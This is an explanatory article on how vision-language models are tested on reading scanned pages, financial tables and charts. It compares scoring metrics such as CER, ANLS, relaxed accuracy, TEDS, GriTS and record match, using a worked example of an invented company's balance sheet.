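# Testing AI models on scanned pages, tables and charts

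## What a test of document reading measures

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a picture of an invoice, a bar chart or a page from an annual report, it can transcribe the contents or answer a question about them. Businesses increasingly use VLMs for this work, and researchers test them with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of pages, each with a task and a reference. The reference is the transcription or answer counted as correct. A grader, usually a program, scores the model's output by comparing it with the reference.

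A model may score low because it failed at extraction, which is getting the right characters, values and structure off the page. Or it may have extracted everything correctly and then failed at downstream reasoning, which is selecting, comparing and calculating with the extracted content to reach an answer. A sharper scan helps only with extraction. Financial documents are a good place to study the difference because small errors in them can have large effects. *ParseBench* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of business documents, gives the example of a 2.0% interest rate transcribed as 0.2%, a tiny change in the text that would distort any financial model built on it.

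### Digital pages and scanned pages

Both kinds of page usually arrive as PDF files. A born-digital PDF, such as one exported from a word processor, has a text layer that stores the text as characters, so a reader can search and copy it. The file need not record paragraphs or reading order. *olmOCR* (Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a toolkit for converting PDFs to text, shows that its own title is stored as a list of single letters, each with a font, a size and a position on the page. A column of figures may be stored only as digits at similar horizontal positions, and software has to work out the table from those positions.

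A scan is a picture of paper inside a PDF. It has no machine-readable text until *optical character recognition* (OCR) converts the image of writing into text. Research on OCR goes back to the 1950s and commercial products to the late 1970s, according to Poznanski and colleagues. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) reports that tools that only read embedded text fail silently on scans, returning nothing or a few fragments. It also found OCR redundant on clean digital PDFs. File search is limited by missing text too. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) puts scanned U.S. Treasury publications in a simulated Dropbox folder, where a search can match only the file names.

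Many real files fall between a clean text layer and a pure scan. *ICJ-Graph* (2026), a collection of International Court of Justice documents, includes recent filings with a scanned cover and a machine-readable body. A document goes to OCR if it averages fewer than 40 characters per page. That check misses text layers that decode to the wrong characters, so a second detector looks for those. *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026), which covers copying tables out of clinical trial protocols, sorts pages into three routes for the same reason: clean text layer, unusable text layer and no text layer. The unusable layer is the most misleading of the three because a broken encoding can produce tidy rows full of wrong characters.

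Benchmark builders who want to test reading from images generally remove the text layer (the machine-readable text embedded in a file), because a model with file tools could copy the exact digits from it. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a set of questions from the software company Databricks about U.S. Treasury Bulletins, covers scans up to 1996 and digital files after that, and its builders strip the embedded text to keep the assessment fair. In *Found but Not Read* (2026), six vision-language models that already had the page images answered more questions correctly once they also received the exact text of those pages. Removing the text layer therefore makes the test harder than the task many users face. Someone whose files are mostly clean digital PDFs can expect better results than the benchmark suggests, provided their system uses the text layer.

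### From the page to the answer

Suppose an analyst asks, "By how many dollars did Harrow Mills's total current liabilities rise during 2024?" Harrow Mills is an invented company whose balance sheet takes up one page of a long scanned annual report. The relevant part reads as follows.

| In thousands of dollars | 31 Dec 2024 | 31 Dec 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trade payables | 2,310 | 2,140 |
| Short-term borrowings | 1,860 | 1,350 |
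| Other current liabilities | 810 | 660 |
| Total current liabilities | 4,980 | 4,150 |

The right answer is $830,000. Six things have to go right on the way to it.

The model has to find the right page. An annual report may contain one balance sheet for the whole group and another for the parent company alone. A model that uses the parent's sheet by mistake can do everything else correctly and still give a wrong answer, say $220,000, that looks plausible. Archives can also contain several versions of the same figure. *OfficeQA Pro* notes that later issues of the Treasury Bulletins revise earlier figures, and that agents (models that work in steps with tools such as file search or code) often settle for the first plausible value they find. If the search fails altogether, the model may give no answer.

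The model then has to recognise the characters. If it reads the 8 in 4,980 as a 6, its answer becomes $810,000. Tambi and colleagues describe a real case from a 1945 Treasury table, where the correct figure is 6,679,298,407.45 and the faint 8 looks like a 6. Other figures on that page show that the digit is an 8. The Harrow Mills page allows a similar check, because the three lines above the total add up to it only if the digit is an 8. Subtraction also increases the relative error. The error of 20 is 0.4% of the cell's value but 2.4% of the difference.

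The model must next recover the rows and columns. Harrow Mills prints the newer year on the left. If the model swaps the two date headings, every digit is still correct, but the answer becomes a *fall* of $830,000. For this reason, *ParseBench* (Zhang and colleagues) treats a table as a collection of records, in which each row is a set of values named by their column headers. Software that uses a table looks values up by header, so one shifted header can make it return the wrong value without any warning.

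Even when the table is intact, the model can pick the wrong cell. If it uses short-term borrowings instead of the total, it gets $510,000, even though it reads and subtracts the figures correctly. Tambi and colleagues anticipate such errors by listing plausible wrong answers for each question, such as the figure from a neighbouring row or year, and checking that their grader would reject them.

The calculation in this question is a single subtraction, and a model that can run code will rarely get it wrong. Choosing what to calculate is harder. If the analyst had asked for a percentage, the answer would be 20%, but a model that divided by the 2024 figure instead of the 2023 one would answer 16.7%. *OfficeQA Pro* records errors such as using the sample variance formula where the question needed population variance, and rounding partway through a calculation.

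Last, the model must state the answer in the right unit. The words "in thousands of dollars" appear once, at the top of the table. A model that misses them can read every digit correctly and still answer $830 instead of $830,000.

The final answer often does not reveal which step failed. A model that wrongly reports a fall of $830,000 may have swapped the headings (an extraction error) or subtracted the wrong way round (a reasoning error). A correct answer can also hide mistakes, because a model that misread the leading 4 in both totals as a 9 would still get a difference of $830,000. In *DISCO*, Benkirane, Asenov and colleagues (2026) object to benchmarks that report only end-to-end accuracy because that figure does not show whether the OCR missed the text, the system misinterpreted the layout or the reasoning went wrong. Their suite tests transcription and question answering separately.

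### Three tasks

Benchmarks cut this chain at different points, depending on what they ask the model to produce.

In page transcription, also known as document parsing, a model converts the whole page into text that keeps its structure, such as Markdown or HTML with tables and reading order, without having to answer a question. For the Harrow Mills page, the ideal output would be everything printed there and nothing else, with the balance sheet as a proper table. This is the closest to a pure test of extraction, though it involves more than recognising characters. The tables in *ParseBench* stay on their original pages, so a parser must also find where each table begins and decide whether two neighbouring ones belong together.

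In named-field extraction, the model has to return only particular items from a document. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) gives a typical request, which lists names such as "company", "date" and "total". The model must return exactly those names with their values, leaving a value empty if the document lacks it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests extraction of the payee, amount, date and bank from bank cheques. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of documents, including receipts, invoices, forms and contracts. Some of these documents share a fixed list of fields for a given business setting, while others come with a list drawn from their own contents, so the test includes fields that could not be predicted in advance.

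What counts as correct depends on the data field. Ferguson and Pennington (2026) point out in *ExtractBench* that an identifier has to match exactly, a quantity may deserve some tolerance, and a name can be right in more than one form. They also distinguish leaving a value out from making one up. The difference matters to a bookkeeper, who is more likely to check a blank than an invented amount.

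Question-answering tests supply a question along with the page and expect a short reply. They can cover the whole chain, but they differ in where they start. Some provide only the single page that contains the answer. *TreasuryQA Bench* gives an agent 1,435 scanned documents, and the agent must find the right one. *OfficeQA Pro* runs its questions once with the full archive and once with only the pages needed, so the second run doesn't test search. Question answering resembles what the analyst wants from the system, but its scores are the hardest to interpret.

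Field extraction falls between the other two. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Text-rich Image Understanding* (Fu, Guan and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, divides the subject into perception (recognising text and layout) and understanding, and puts field extraction under understanding, along with question answering. That seems fair, since a model has to know that "amount due" on one invoice and "total" on another may mean the same thing. But on a crumpled receipt most of the difficulty may be in reading the digits, so a field extraction score can combine perception and understanding in unknown proportions.

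### Two system designs

The older design runs OCR first and passes only the text to a language model. The newer design gives the page image directly to a VLM. In the usual VLM, as Fu and colleagues describe it, a visual encoder turns the image into numerical features, a connector converts those into a form the language model accepts, and the language model writes the reply.

Each design has typical weaknesses. In the OCR-first design, a recognition error carries over into every later step, and Ji and colleagues add that plain OCR text loses layout that would have helped to identify a field. Benkirane and colleagues say this design handles long documents efficiently. A VLM keeps the layout but needs high resolution to read fine print, and it may invent text where the image is unclear. When Poznanski and colleagues prompted models with only the page image, the models tended to complete unfinished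 sentences, or to make up longer passages where the image was ambiguous. On a balance sheet, the equivalent would be a plausible number that does not appear on the page.

The designs overlap, since many specialist parsers (models or services built only for document parsing) are themselves small VLMs. *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) sorts parsers into pipelines, which analyse the layout, recognise each region and merge the results, and end-to-end models, which go from page image to Markdown in one pass. *MDPBench* (2026) cites a similar trade-off between these two types, in which pipelines accumulate errors from one tool to the next and end-to-end models are prone to hallucination on full pages. Some systems use both extracted text and the page image. The olmOCR toolkit gives its VLM the page image and any text the PDF contains, and several of the agents in *TreasuryQA Bench* call a hosted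 OCR service and also view the page directly.

Whether the system writes down an intermediate text matters most for testing. If it does, a researcher can check whether the system misread an 8 as a 6 before any reasoning began. The researcher can also replace that text with a correct transcription, known as oracle text, and see whether the answer improves. A VLM that goes straight from image to answer leaves no such record, so locating its errors takes more elaborate experiments.

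### Why charts differ from tables

When a chart's values are printed as labels on its bars, reading it is much like reading a table. Many charts have no such labels, so the reader must estimate each value from the position of a mark against an axis. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls these non-annotated charts.

Suppose Harrow Mills also shows its current liabilities as a bar chart, with axis marks at four and five million dollars. The 2024 bar ends just short of the upper mark. One careful person might read it as 4.95 million and another as five million, and neither would be mistaken. In the table, 4,950 would be wrong. Exact matching therefore suits the table but not the unlabelled chart, so benchmarks accept chart answers within some margin. A full transcription of a chart also has no single correct form. Zhang and colleagues ask in *ParseBench*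 whether a continuous line showing a share price should become daily, weekly or monthly values.

*Do MLLMs See What We See?* (2026) catalogues several clear errors, including reporting 40 for a mark that lines up with 50 on the axis, misinterpreting a colour and looking at the wrong bar. It classes them all as perception errors. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* describes much the same act, estimating a value from an axis, but treats it as visual *reasoning*, in contrast to recognising printed text. There is reasonable agreement on where reading stops and reasoning starts for tables, but for unlabelled charts, a claim that models "fail to reason" may mean only that they misjudge where a bar ends.

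### Kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence help to separate these failures.

- Analysis of scoring formulas shows which errors a score punishes and which it lets through, whatever model is under test.
- Comparisons of models on one benchmark show which system does better on that material, though seldom why.
- Controlled experiments change one thing and hold the rest fixed, as *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) does by presenting the same pages as clean, digitally degraded and recaptured images, and so they can show what causes a drop.
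- Failure analysis of agents follows wrong answers back through the recorded steps and can show where in the chain they arose, as far as the record goes.
- Checks on the benchmarks themselves, meaning their answer keys, graders and rankings, show how much of a result comes from the test and not from the model.

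## How transcribed text, short answers and numbers are scored

Suppose the Harrow Mills income statement gives revenue for 2024 as 48,213, in thousands of dollars. One model reads 43,213 and another reads 48,218. Each answer has one wrong digit, but the first is off by $5 million and the second by $5,000. Most scoring formulas treat the two errors as equal, and one very common formula marks the second answer correct.

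### Character and word error rates

Character error rate (CER) is the standard score for OCR. A program finds the smallest number of single-character edits that would turn the reference into the output. An edit replaces, deletes or inserts one character, and the total is called the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance. The program then divides by the length of the reference:

CER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / characters in the reference

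The string 48,213 has six characters, counting the comma. Each misreading needs one substitution, so both have a CER of 1/6, or 16.7%. Word error rate (WER) applies the same formula to whole words. A number normally counts as one word, so both misreadings have a WER of 100%. On a page of 3,000 characters, though, either error would add only 0.03 percentage points to the CER. CER and WER can exceed 100%, because a long output may need more insertions than the reference has characters or words.

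WER is common in speech recognition too. *MultiFinBen* (Peng, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of financial tasks, uses it for recordings of earnings calls. WER works less well for scripts without spaces between words, because a program must first divide the text into words, and its mistakes affect the score.

Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, criticise CER for weighting every edit equally. In one of their examples, "strategically" is transcribed as "strategicallv", which any reader can correct. In another, the agency acronym AGFD becomes ACFD, which names a different organisation and gives the reader no sign of an error. Both count as one edit. Their alternative, semCER, keeps the formula but gives each edit a severity between 0 and 1, which a language model assigns after reading the edit in its line. The highest level is for errors that leave text that reads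 perfectly well but is false.

When human readers judged pairs of transcriptions that CER and semCER ranked in opposite order, English readers agreed with semCER 71% of the time and with normalised CER, which ignores case, spaces and punctuation, 58% of the time. Vietnamese readers agreed with semCER and normalised CER about equally often. On ordinary whole transcriptions, normalised CER did at least as well as semCER, with a rank correlation with English readers' ratings of 0.93 against 0.89. So CER is a reasonable measure of how good a long transcription is overall, for instance when people will mainly search the text, but a poor guide to which errors need fixing.

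This weakness matters more for numbers than for words. A misspelled word often looks wrong, although Nguyen and Zang found that a general VLM's wrong letters form real words far more often than chance would. A misread digit nearly always leaves a valid number. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, notes that a lost minus sign, which counts as one edit, can matter far more than a wrong letter in a paragraph. The paper proposes a framework and reports no experiments, but this point follows from the formula alone.

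### Shared words: ROUGE-1

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the output and the reference have in common. Chin-Yew Lin introduced the ROUGE family of scores in 2004 to grade automatic summaries. Ignoring word order is sensible there, since two good summaries can present the same facts in a different order. The usual version combines two fractions:

recall = shared words / words in the reference

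precision = shared words / words in the output

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "Revenue 48,213 Costs 39,870" and a model writes "Revenue 39,870 Costs 48,213". The output turns a profit into a loss, but ROUGE-1 is still a perfect 1.0 because all four words are present and the formula doesn't link numbers to their labels. WER, which takes word order into account, is 50%. ROUGE-1 is therefore a doubtful choice for financial tables, yet Peng and colleagues use it for their two tests of reading financial documents from images.

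The score also depends on how the software splits text into words. Suppose the number is the whole answer. If the software treats 48,213 as one word, both misreadings score zero. If it splits the number at the comma into "48" and "213", each misreading gets one of the two words right and scores 0.5.

Other scores also ignore order. *PlotPick* (2026), which tests data extraction from scientific figures, compares the extracted and reference numbers as unlabelled sets. As the paper acknowledges, this does not check whether a value belongs to the right series or point in time. *The Character Error Vector* (2026) ignores order to avoid penalising a parser for reading columns in an unexpected sequence, and instead compares how often each character appears on a page. These scores can show whether the right material is present, but tables also need a test of their structure.

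### ANLS

Average normalised Levenshtein similarity (ANLS) is a score for short answers. Biten, Tito and colleagues (2019), in *Scene Text Visual Question Answering*, introduced it for questions about writing in photographs, such as shop signs and train destinations. They wanted a model that found the right text but misread a few characters to receive some credit. For each question the calculation is:

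distance = edit distance / length of the longer string

score = 1 − distance if the distance is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise

If a question has several accepted answers, the best match counts. ANLS is the average score over all questions. Both misreadings of 48,213 have a distance of 1/6, so each scores 0.83.

Biten and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.5 because they reasoned that an answer with half its characters wrong is probably a different piece of text from the image, not a misreading of the right one. ANLS is thus a rough way to separate reading errors from selection errors. It works fairly well for words, because two unrelated names rarely share half their letters in the same places. It works less well for numbers, because they use only ten digits and neighbouring figures in accounts often resemble each other. In the Harrow Mills balance sheet, total current liabilities were 4,980 in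 2024 and 4,150 in 2023. A model that takes the figure from the wrong year gets three of the five characters right and scores 0.6.

The penalty for one wrong digit also shrinks as numbers get longer. Under the original ANLS formula, the score is zero for a one-digit or two-digit answer, 0.67 for a three-digit answer, and 0.83 for 48,213. *Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation (DUDE)* (2023), which adapts ANLS to unanswerable questions, keeps a similarity of exactly 0.5, which the original formula changes to zero. An answer of 13 therefore gets half credit under DUDE instead of none when the reference is 12.

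ANLS became well known through DocVQA, a benchmark of 50,000 questions about images of letters, forms, reports and other documents. *DocVQA* (Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, 2020) used ANLS as its main score because no OCR is perfect, and reported exact matches as a second score. The best model in the paper had an ANLS of 0.665 but matched the reference exactly on only 55.8% of questions. Human volunteers reached 0.981 and 94.4%. As *Keep Images in Sight* (2026) notes, a higher ANLS does not necessarily mean more exact matches. Partial credit is reasonable for a name or an address that a person will recognise despite errors. The exact-match score is more useful for someone copying invoice totals into a ledger, particularly since almost all of the most frequent answers in DocVQA are numbers.

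### Exact match and substring match

Exact match gives 1 if the output equals the reference and 0 otherwise. It suits account numbers and printed amounts, where an almost correct answer has no value.

TAT-DQA, a set of questions about financial reports, is scored by exact match and F1. *Towards Complex Document Understanding By Discrete Reasoning* (2022), which introduced the benchmark, adapts exact match to numbers by taking account of their sign and their scale, such as thousands or millions. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words in text answers, but a numerical answer gets zero unless the predicted number multiplied by the predicted scale equals the reference exactly. The paper's own model therefore had a higher F1 (58.3) than exact match (41.1) on answers copied from a stretch of text, but scored 42.7 on both measures for arithmetic questions.

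Substring match is looser and passes any output that contains the reference. This is useful when models reply in sentences. If the reference is "48,213", then "Revenue was 48,213" passes, but so do "148,213" and a reply that lists every figure on the page. Mathew and colleagues ran into this problem when they checked how often the OCR text of a page contained the answer. The most common answer in their data was "2", which also occurs inside "2020". They found the reference in the OCR text for 87% of test questions when they counted any run of characters, but for 77% when they matched whole words. A pass therefore shows that the model probably located the answer, but not that it gave only that answer.

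### Relaxed accuracy

Relaxed accuracy treats the output as a quantity. A number counts as correct if it lies within a set percentage of the reference, usually 5%:

|output − reference| / |reference| ≤ 0.05

The rule goes back to *PlotQA* (2019), a set of questions about scientific plots, which describes exact match as very strict for decimal values. *ChartQA* (2022), now one of the best-known chart benchmarks, adopted the same tolerance for numbers and kept exact match for everything else. The formula divides by the reference value, so a reference of zero needs special treatment. *Keep Images in Sight* requires exact agreement in that case, while *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) puts a tiny constant in the denominator, which has almost the same effect.

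The two misreadings get different results only under this score, where 43,213 fails because it is 10.4% off and 48,218 passes because it is 0.01% off.

| Score | 43,213 | 48,218 | Suitable use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CER | 16.7% | 16.7% | Overall quality of a long transcription |
| WER | 100% | 100% | Running text and speech |
| ROUGE-1 (number as one word) | 0 | 0 | Whether the right words are present, in any order |
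| ANLS | 0.83 | 0.83 | Names and short phrases |
| Exact match | Fail | Fail | Identifiers and printed amounts |
| Substring match | Fail | Fail | Whether a wordy reply contains the answer |
| Relaxed accuracy (5%) | Fail | Pass | Values estimated from unlabelled charts |

A 5% tolerance is very generous for a printed figure. Every whole number from 45,803 to 50,623 would count as a correct reading of 48,213, so a model could get the last three digits wrong and still pass. The problem is worse for years. *EvoChart* (2024) points out that 1995 passes when the right answer is 2008, as does any year from 1908 to 2108. *ChartQAPro* (2025) therefore requires an exact match for years, keeps 5% for other numbers and uses ANLS for text. *EvoChart* goes further and labels each question in advance. The answer must be exact if the chart prints the value, and within 5% if the reader has to estimate it.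 This seems the better rule, because a single tolerance for a whole benchmark ignores the difference between reading a printed value and estimating one.

The choice of tolerance can also change how far apart two systems seem. *ChartAgent* (2025) describes an agent that measures charts with image-analysis tools, and reports accuracy at six tolerances. At 0.1%, the agent scored 40.2% and the general model GPT-4o 39.2%. At 5%, they scored 71.4% and 54.5%. The tools evidently helped the agent get close to the right value, but seldom almost exactly right. Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because another system's accuracy falls slightly when the tolerance widens from 5% to 10%, which could not happen if the same answers had been scored at both tolerances.

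Financial benchmarks tend to allow less numerical error. *Improved LLM Agents for Financial Document Question Answering* (2025) accepts 0.979 as a match for 0.98, which allows for little more than rounding. TreasuryQA Bench accepts only a narrow range around each figure.

### How format changes a score

A model can find the right figure and still lose marks for how it writes it. The table below shows how ANLS and substring match score five possible answers, with no clean-up beforehand. The reference is still 48,213, and all five answers fail exact match.

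| Answer | Is it right? | ANLS | Substring match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48213 | Yes | 0.83 | Fail |
| $48,213 thousand | Yes | 0 | Pass |
| Revenue was 48,213 | Yes | 0 | Pass |
| (48,213) | No, wrong sign | 0.75 | Pass |
| 148,213 | No, about three times too high | 0.86 | Pass |

A wrong answer has the highest ANLS, and two correct answers score zero. The answer in the fourth row is in brackets, which mark a negative number in accounting. Relaxed accuracy would reject it if the grading program read the brackets as a minus sign, because −48,213 is 200% away from the reference, but would accept it if the program removed the brackets.

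Wordy replies cause the same problem in practice. Benkirane and colleagues observed that models often found the right information but scored low on ANLS or exact match because of how they presented it. In the most extreme case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, answered DocVQA questions directly from the page image. Its replies contained the reference answer 90% of the time, but its ANLS was 0.07 and its exact-match rate was 5%. Someone who saw only the ANLS would think the model could hardly read. A clear instruction to return only the value might well have removed most of the gap.

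ANLS doesn't work when the reference answer is a paragraph, because two correct paragraphs can differ in most of their characters. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) compared ANLS with scores from an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another model's answer is right. On a scale of 0 to 100, ANLS ranged from 0 to 8.7 and the judge's scores from 37 to 92. One model had an ANLS of 0.0 and a judged score of 91.8. Judges also make mistakes, but a difference that large comes mostly from using a short-answer score on long answers.

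### What normalisation can hide

To reduce such accidents, graders usually normalise the output and the reference first, for example by removing currency signs and thousands separators. Some rules are harmless: *InfographicVQA* (2021) computes ANLS on lower-cased strings, so "Revenue" and "revenue" count as the same word. Other rules delete characters that carry meaning.

OCR benchmarks often apply a filter that keeps letters and digits and drops spaces, punctuation and symbols. Nguyen and Zang used such a filter for their normalised CER, and it worked well for ordinary text. It would be dangerous for amounts, because 48,213, 482.13 and (48,213) all become 48213. Removing only the commas can still make a serious error look smaller. In Lonkar's example, 1,250.00 is transcribed as 12,500.00. With the commas, the two strings are three edits apart and the ANLS is 0.67. Without them, the only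 error is an extra zero and the ANLS rises to 0.88, although the amount is still ten times too large.

*TAT-QA* (2021), the text-based predecessor of TAT-DQA, took its scoring method from an earlier benchmark but changed the program, which had dropped minus signs before comparing numbers, to keep them. In a later sample of 100 errors by the *TAT-DQA* model, 19 had the wrong sign. For example, the model gave a change in raw materials as 8,346 when the right answer was −8,346. The old program would have marked an answer like that correct.

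Units are harder because no rule works everywhere. *ChartAgent* uses GPT-4o to standardise answers before a program compares them. In one example "4K" becomes 4000, and in another, where the reference is 5, "5K" becomes 5. The second conversion is fair if the chart's axis is already in thousands, but otherwise it hides a thousandfold error. In a manual check of 100 examples per dataset, over 97% of the standardised answers were right. That is good for a general chart benchmark, but a grader error rate of up to 3% could matter when two strong systems are only a point or two apart.

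If a benchmark requires the number and its scale as separate answers, the grader doesn't have to guess whether a missing scale word was an oversight or an error. *TAT-LLM* (2024), which trains a model on TAT-DQA among other datasets, uses a separate field for each and limits the scale to none, percent, thousand, million or billion. For Harrow Mills, "48,213" with "thousand" is right and "48,213" with "none" is wrong.

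Reporting results before and after normalisation also helps, because readers can see how much of a model's score depends on it. *Architecture Matters More Than Scale* (2026) reports raw and corrected versions of both exact match and a tolerance-based score for questions about financial reports. Lonkar similarly recommends storing each value exactly as printed, alongside its normalised form and the rule that connects them. For example, a record would contain the string "1.250,00 EUR", the amount 1250.00 and a note of the number convention used. If the stored amount were 1.25 instead, a reviewer could see that the model had read the page correctly but the conversion had gone wrong.

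## How tables, charts and whole pages are scored

Scores for text and short answers compare two strings. A parser that transcribes a page returns structured output, where the meaning depends on the arrangement as well as the characters. This output is harder to grade because two correct transcriptions of a table can look quite different, while changing two cells can make the whole table useless.

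Suppose a page prints this table.

| Item | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 120 | 150 |
| Costs | 80 | 90 |

A parser may write a table in HTML, Markdown or LaTeX. In HTML, it may give the headings a special tag or treat them as ordinary cells. If a heading stretches over two columns, one parser may write it once and record the span, while another repeats it in each column. Ouyang, Qu and colleagues (2024) found in *OmniDocBench* that some models put a table's caption inside the table and others write it as plain text. Graders usually convert every table to HTML before comparing them, but that removes only some of the variation.

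Now take two outputs that differ from the reference. Error A swaps the two year headings and leaves the figures where they were.

| Item | 2025 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 120 | 150 |
| Costs | 80 | 90 |

Every figure now belongs to the wrong year, and rising revenue looks like falling revenue. Change B moves each heading together with its column.

| Item | 2025 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
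| Revenue | 150 | 120 |
| Costs | 90 | 80 |

Anyone who looks up a figure by item and year still gets the right answer. For someone who wants the data, B should score far higher than A, but the two best-known table metrics rank A higher.

### Tables as trees: TEDS

Tree-edit-distance-based similarity (TEDS) is the usual score for tables. Zhong, ShafieiBavani and Jimeno Yepes (2019), in *Image-based table recognition*, introduced it together with a collection of 568,000 table images from scientific articles. It treats the HTML as a tree, in which the table branches into rows and the rows branch into cells. A program finds the cheapest set of edits that turns one tree into the other. Inserting or deleting a node costs 1, and so does changing how many rows or columns a cell spans. Changing a cell's text costs the edit distance between the two texts, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. (The paper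 calls this cost a "similarity", which must be a slip, since identical cells would then cost the most.)

TEDS = 1 − total cost of the edits / number of nodes in the larger tree

The example has 13 nodes (the table, three rows and nine cells). In A, two headings each change by one character in four, so the edit distance is 0.5 and TEDS is 1 − 0.5/13, or 0.96. In B, the headings again add 0.5, each revenue figure adds a third and each cost figure adds a half. The total is 2.17, and TEDS is 0.83. The published tree also has one node for the table's head and one for its body. With those 15 nodes the scores are 0.97 and 0.86, so A, the ruined table, still scores higher than B.

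This happens because TEDS gives a heading cell the same weight as any other cell, although a heading determines what a whole column means. A also loses little because "2024" and "2025" are nearly the same string. The penalty shrinks as the table grows. With 30 rows of figures instead of two, the tree has 125 nodes and A scores 0.996, although 60 figures now have the wrong year instead of four.

Zhong and colleagues tested their score, TEDS, by damaging tables on purpose and comparing it with an older measure, which counts how many pairs of neighbouring cells survive. In one table they moved 90% of the top row's cells down, so that the headings no longer lined up. The older measure still gave 80%, while TEDS fell to 35%. In another they gave each character a 10% chance of being altered. The older measure fell to 19%, while TEDS stayed at 93%. They count this as a strength of TEDS, since most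 of the text was intact, but for numerical tables it looks more like a weakness. One value in the damaged table had changed from 10.07 to 1a.07. The stray letter makes that error easy to spot, but a wrong digit in the same place would have lowered TEDS by the same amount and been much harder to notice.

Differences in tags can lower a TEDS score more than errors in content. *PubTables-v2* (2025) explains that TEDS takes account of the HTML tags that mark column headings. Under the published scoring rules, replacing an ordinary cell with a heading cell adds 1 to the edit distance. If a parser tagged the three headings in the example differently from the reference, it could lose 3/13 of the score, almost a quarter, for a table that looks identical. Zhong and colleagues avoided the problem in their own data by giving all cells the same tag, and anyone who grades other systems' output needs to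 convert the tags in a similar way. A variant called TEDS-S ignores the text and compares only structure, so it gives both A and B a perfect 1.

### Tables as grids: GriTS

Smock, Pesala and Abraham (2022), in *GriTS*, object that a table is a grid, but TEDS represents it as a tree, which treats rows and columns unequally. If a parser drops one row from the example, the tree loses four nodes (the row and its three cells) and TEDS is 0.69. If it drops a column, the tree loses only three nodes and TEDS is 0.77. They found the same imbalance when they removed rows or columns from 44,381 real tables.

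Grid table similarity (GriTS) pairs up the cells of two tables directly. A program looks for the pairing with the highest total similarity. It may skip rows and columns in either table but has to keep the rest in order. Separate versions compare the cells' layout, their position on the page and their text. In the text version, the similarity of two cells depends on the longest sequence of characters they share in the same order, with gaps allowed. For example, "2024" and "2025" share "202", three characters of four, so their similarity is 0.75.

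GriTS = 2 × total similarity of the paired cells / (cells in the reference + cells in the output)

A missing row and a missing column now both give 0.80. Finding the best pairing is impractical for large tables, so the program aligns rows and columns separately. Smock and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the true score, and the program's score was below it by an average of at most 0.0005, so the shortcut has little effect on scores.

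GriTS does no better than TEDS with the swapped headings. In A, seven cells match perfectly and two have a similarity of 0.75, which gives 8.5/9, or 0.94. B gets 0.76. The penalty for B is deliberate, because Smock and colleagues require a good score to take the order of rows and columns into account. This makes sense if a person will check the transcription against the page, since reordered columns make checking harder, but it doesn't justify scoring A higher than B.

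### Tables as records

Zhang and colleagues make this complaint about both scores in *ParseBench*. TEDS and GriTS, they argue, heavily penalise a change in column order that preserves every relationship between heading and value, but only mildly penalise lost or swapped headings. Their alternative, record match, compares records, with the headings as keys, and ignores the order of rows and columns. The first row of the example becomes Item: Revenue, 2024: 120, 2025: 150. A program pairs the records of the two tables in the most favourable way and scores each pair:

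record score = shared keys with equal values / all distinct keys in the two records

record match = sum of the record scores / number of records in the larger table

In A, only the value under "Item" is correct in each row, so both records score 1/3, and so does the table. In B, every key has the correct value, so the score is 1. ParseBench's published table score, GTRM, is the unweighted average of GriTS and record match.

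| Score | A: headings swapped | B: whole columns swapped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TEDS (13 nodes) | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| TEDS (15 nodes) | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| GriTS (text version) | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Record match | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| GTRM | 0.64 | 0.88 |

GTRM gets the order right, but it still gives A almost two-thirds of the marks even though every figure in its table is under the wrong year. Record match alone would be more informative for someone who plans to load tables into a database.

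Record match gives no partial credit, which suits printed amounts but makes the score very sensitive to errors in headings. If a parser reads the heading 2024 as 2O24, with a letter O, each pair of records shares only two keys out of four and the score falls to 0.5. That penalty is fair if software will search for "2024" but harsh if a person will read the table. If a parser swaps the table's rows and columns, the score is zero, even though every figure keeps both its labels.

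Ignoring row order can also hide a serious error. Many balance sheets list "Borrowings" twice, under current and non-current liabilities. If a parser swaps the two rows, the company's short-term debt becomes its long-term debt. The collection of records is unchanged, so record match is still 1. Zhang and colleagues accept that the method doesn't suit every table, such as those with headings on both the top and the side. Reviewers flag such tables by hand, and ParseBench reports only GriTS for them.

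The same arithmetic works for named fields, which usually come as JSON, a text format that pairs keys such as "total" with values. If the grader divides by the number of keys that appear in either the reference or the output, missing and invented fields both lower the score. Dividing only by the reference keys leaves invented fields unpenalized, while dividing only by the output keys lets a model raise its score by leaving out difficult fields.

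A grader needs to match the items in a model's list to the correct items before scoring them. Suppose an invoice has three different line items and the model omits the first. A grader that compares items by position finds none right, whereas one that first pairs the most similar items finds two right and one missing. Smock and colleagues describe the same problem in tables, where one wrongly split cell can shift all the later cells by one position.

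### Charts

A parser usually turns a chart into a table, but the page has no printed table to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues therefore check only a few data points per chart, ten at most. Each point has a value, one or more labels (such as a series name and a year) and a tolerance. An AI model proposed the points and people verified them. The benchmark has 4,864 points for 1,039 charts, fewer than five per chart on average.

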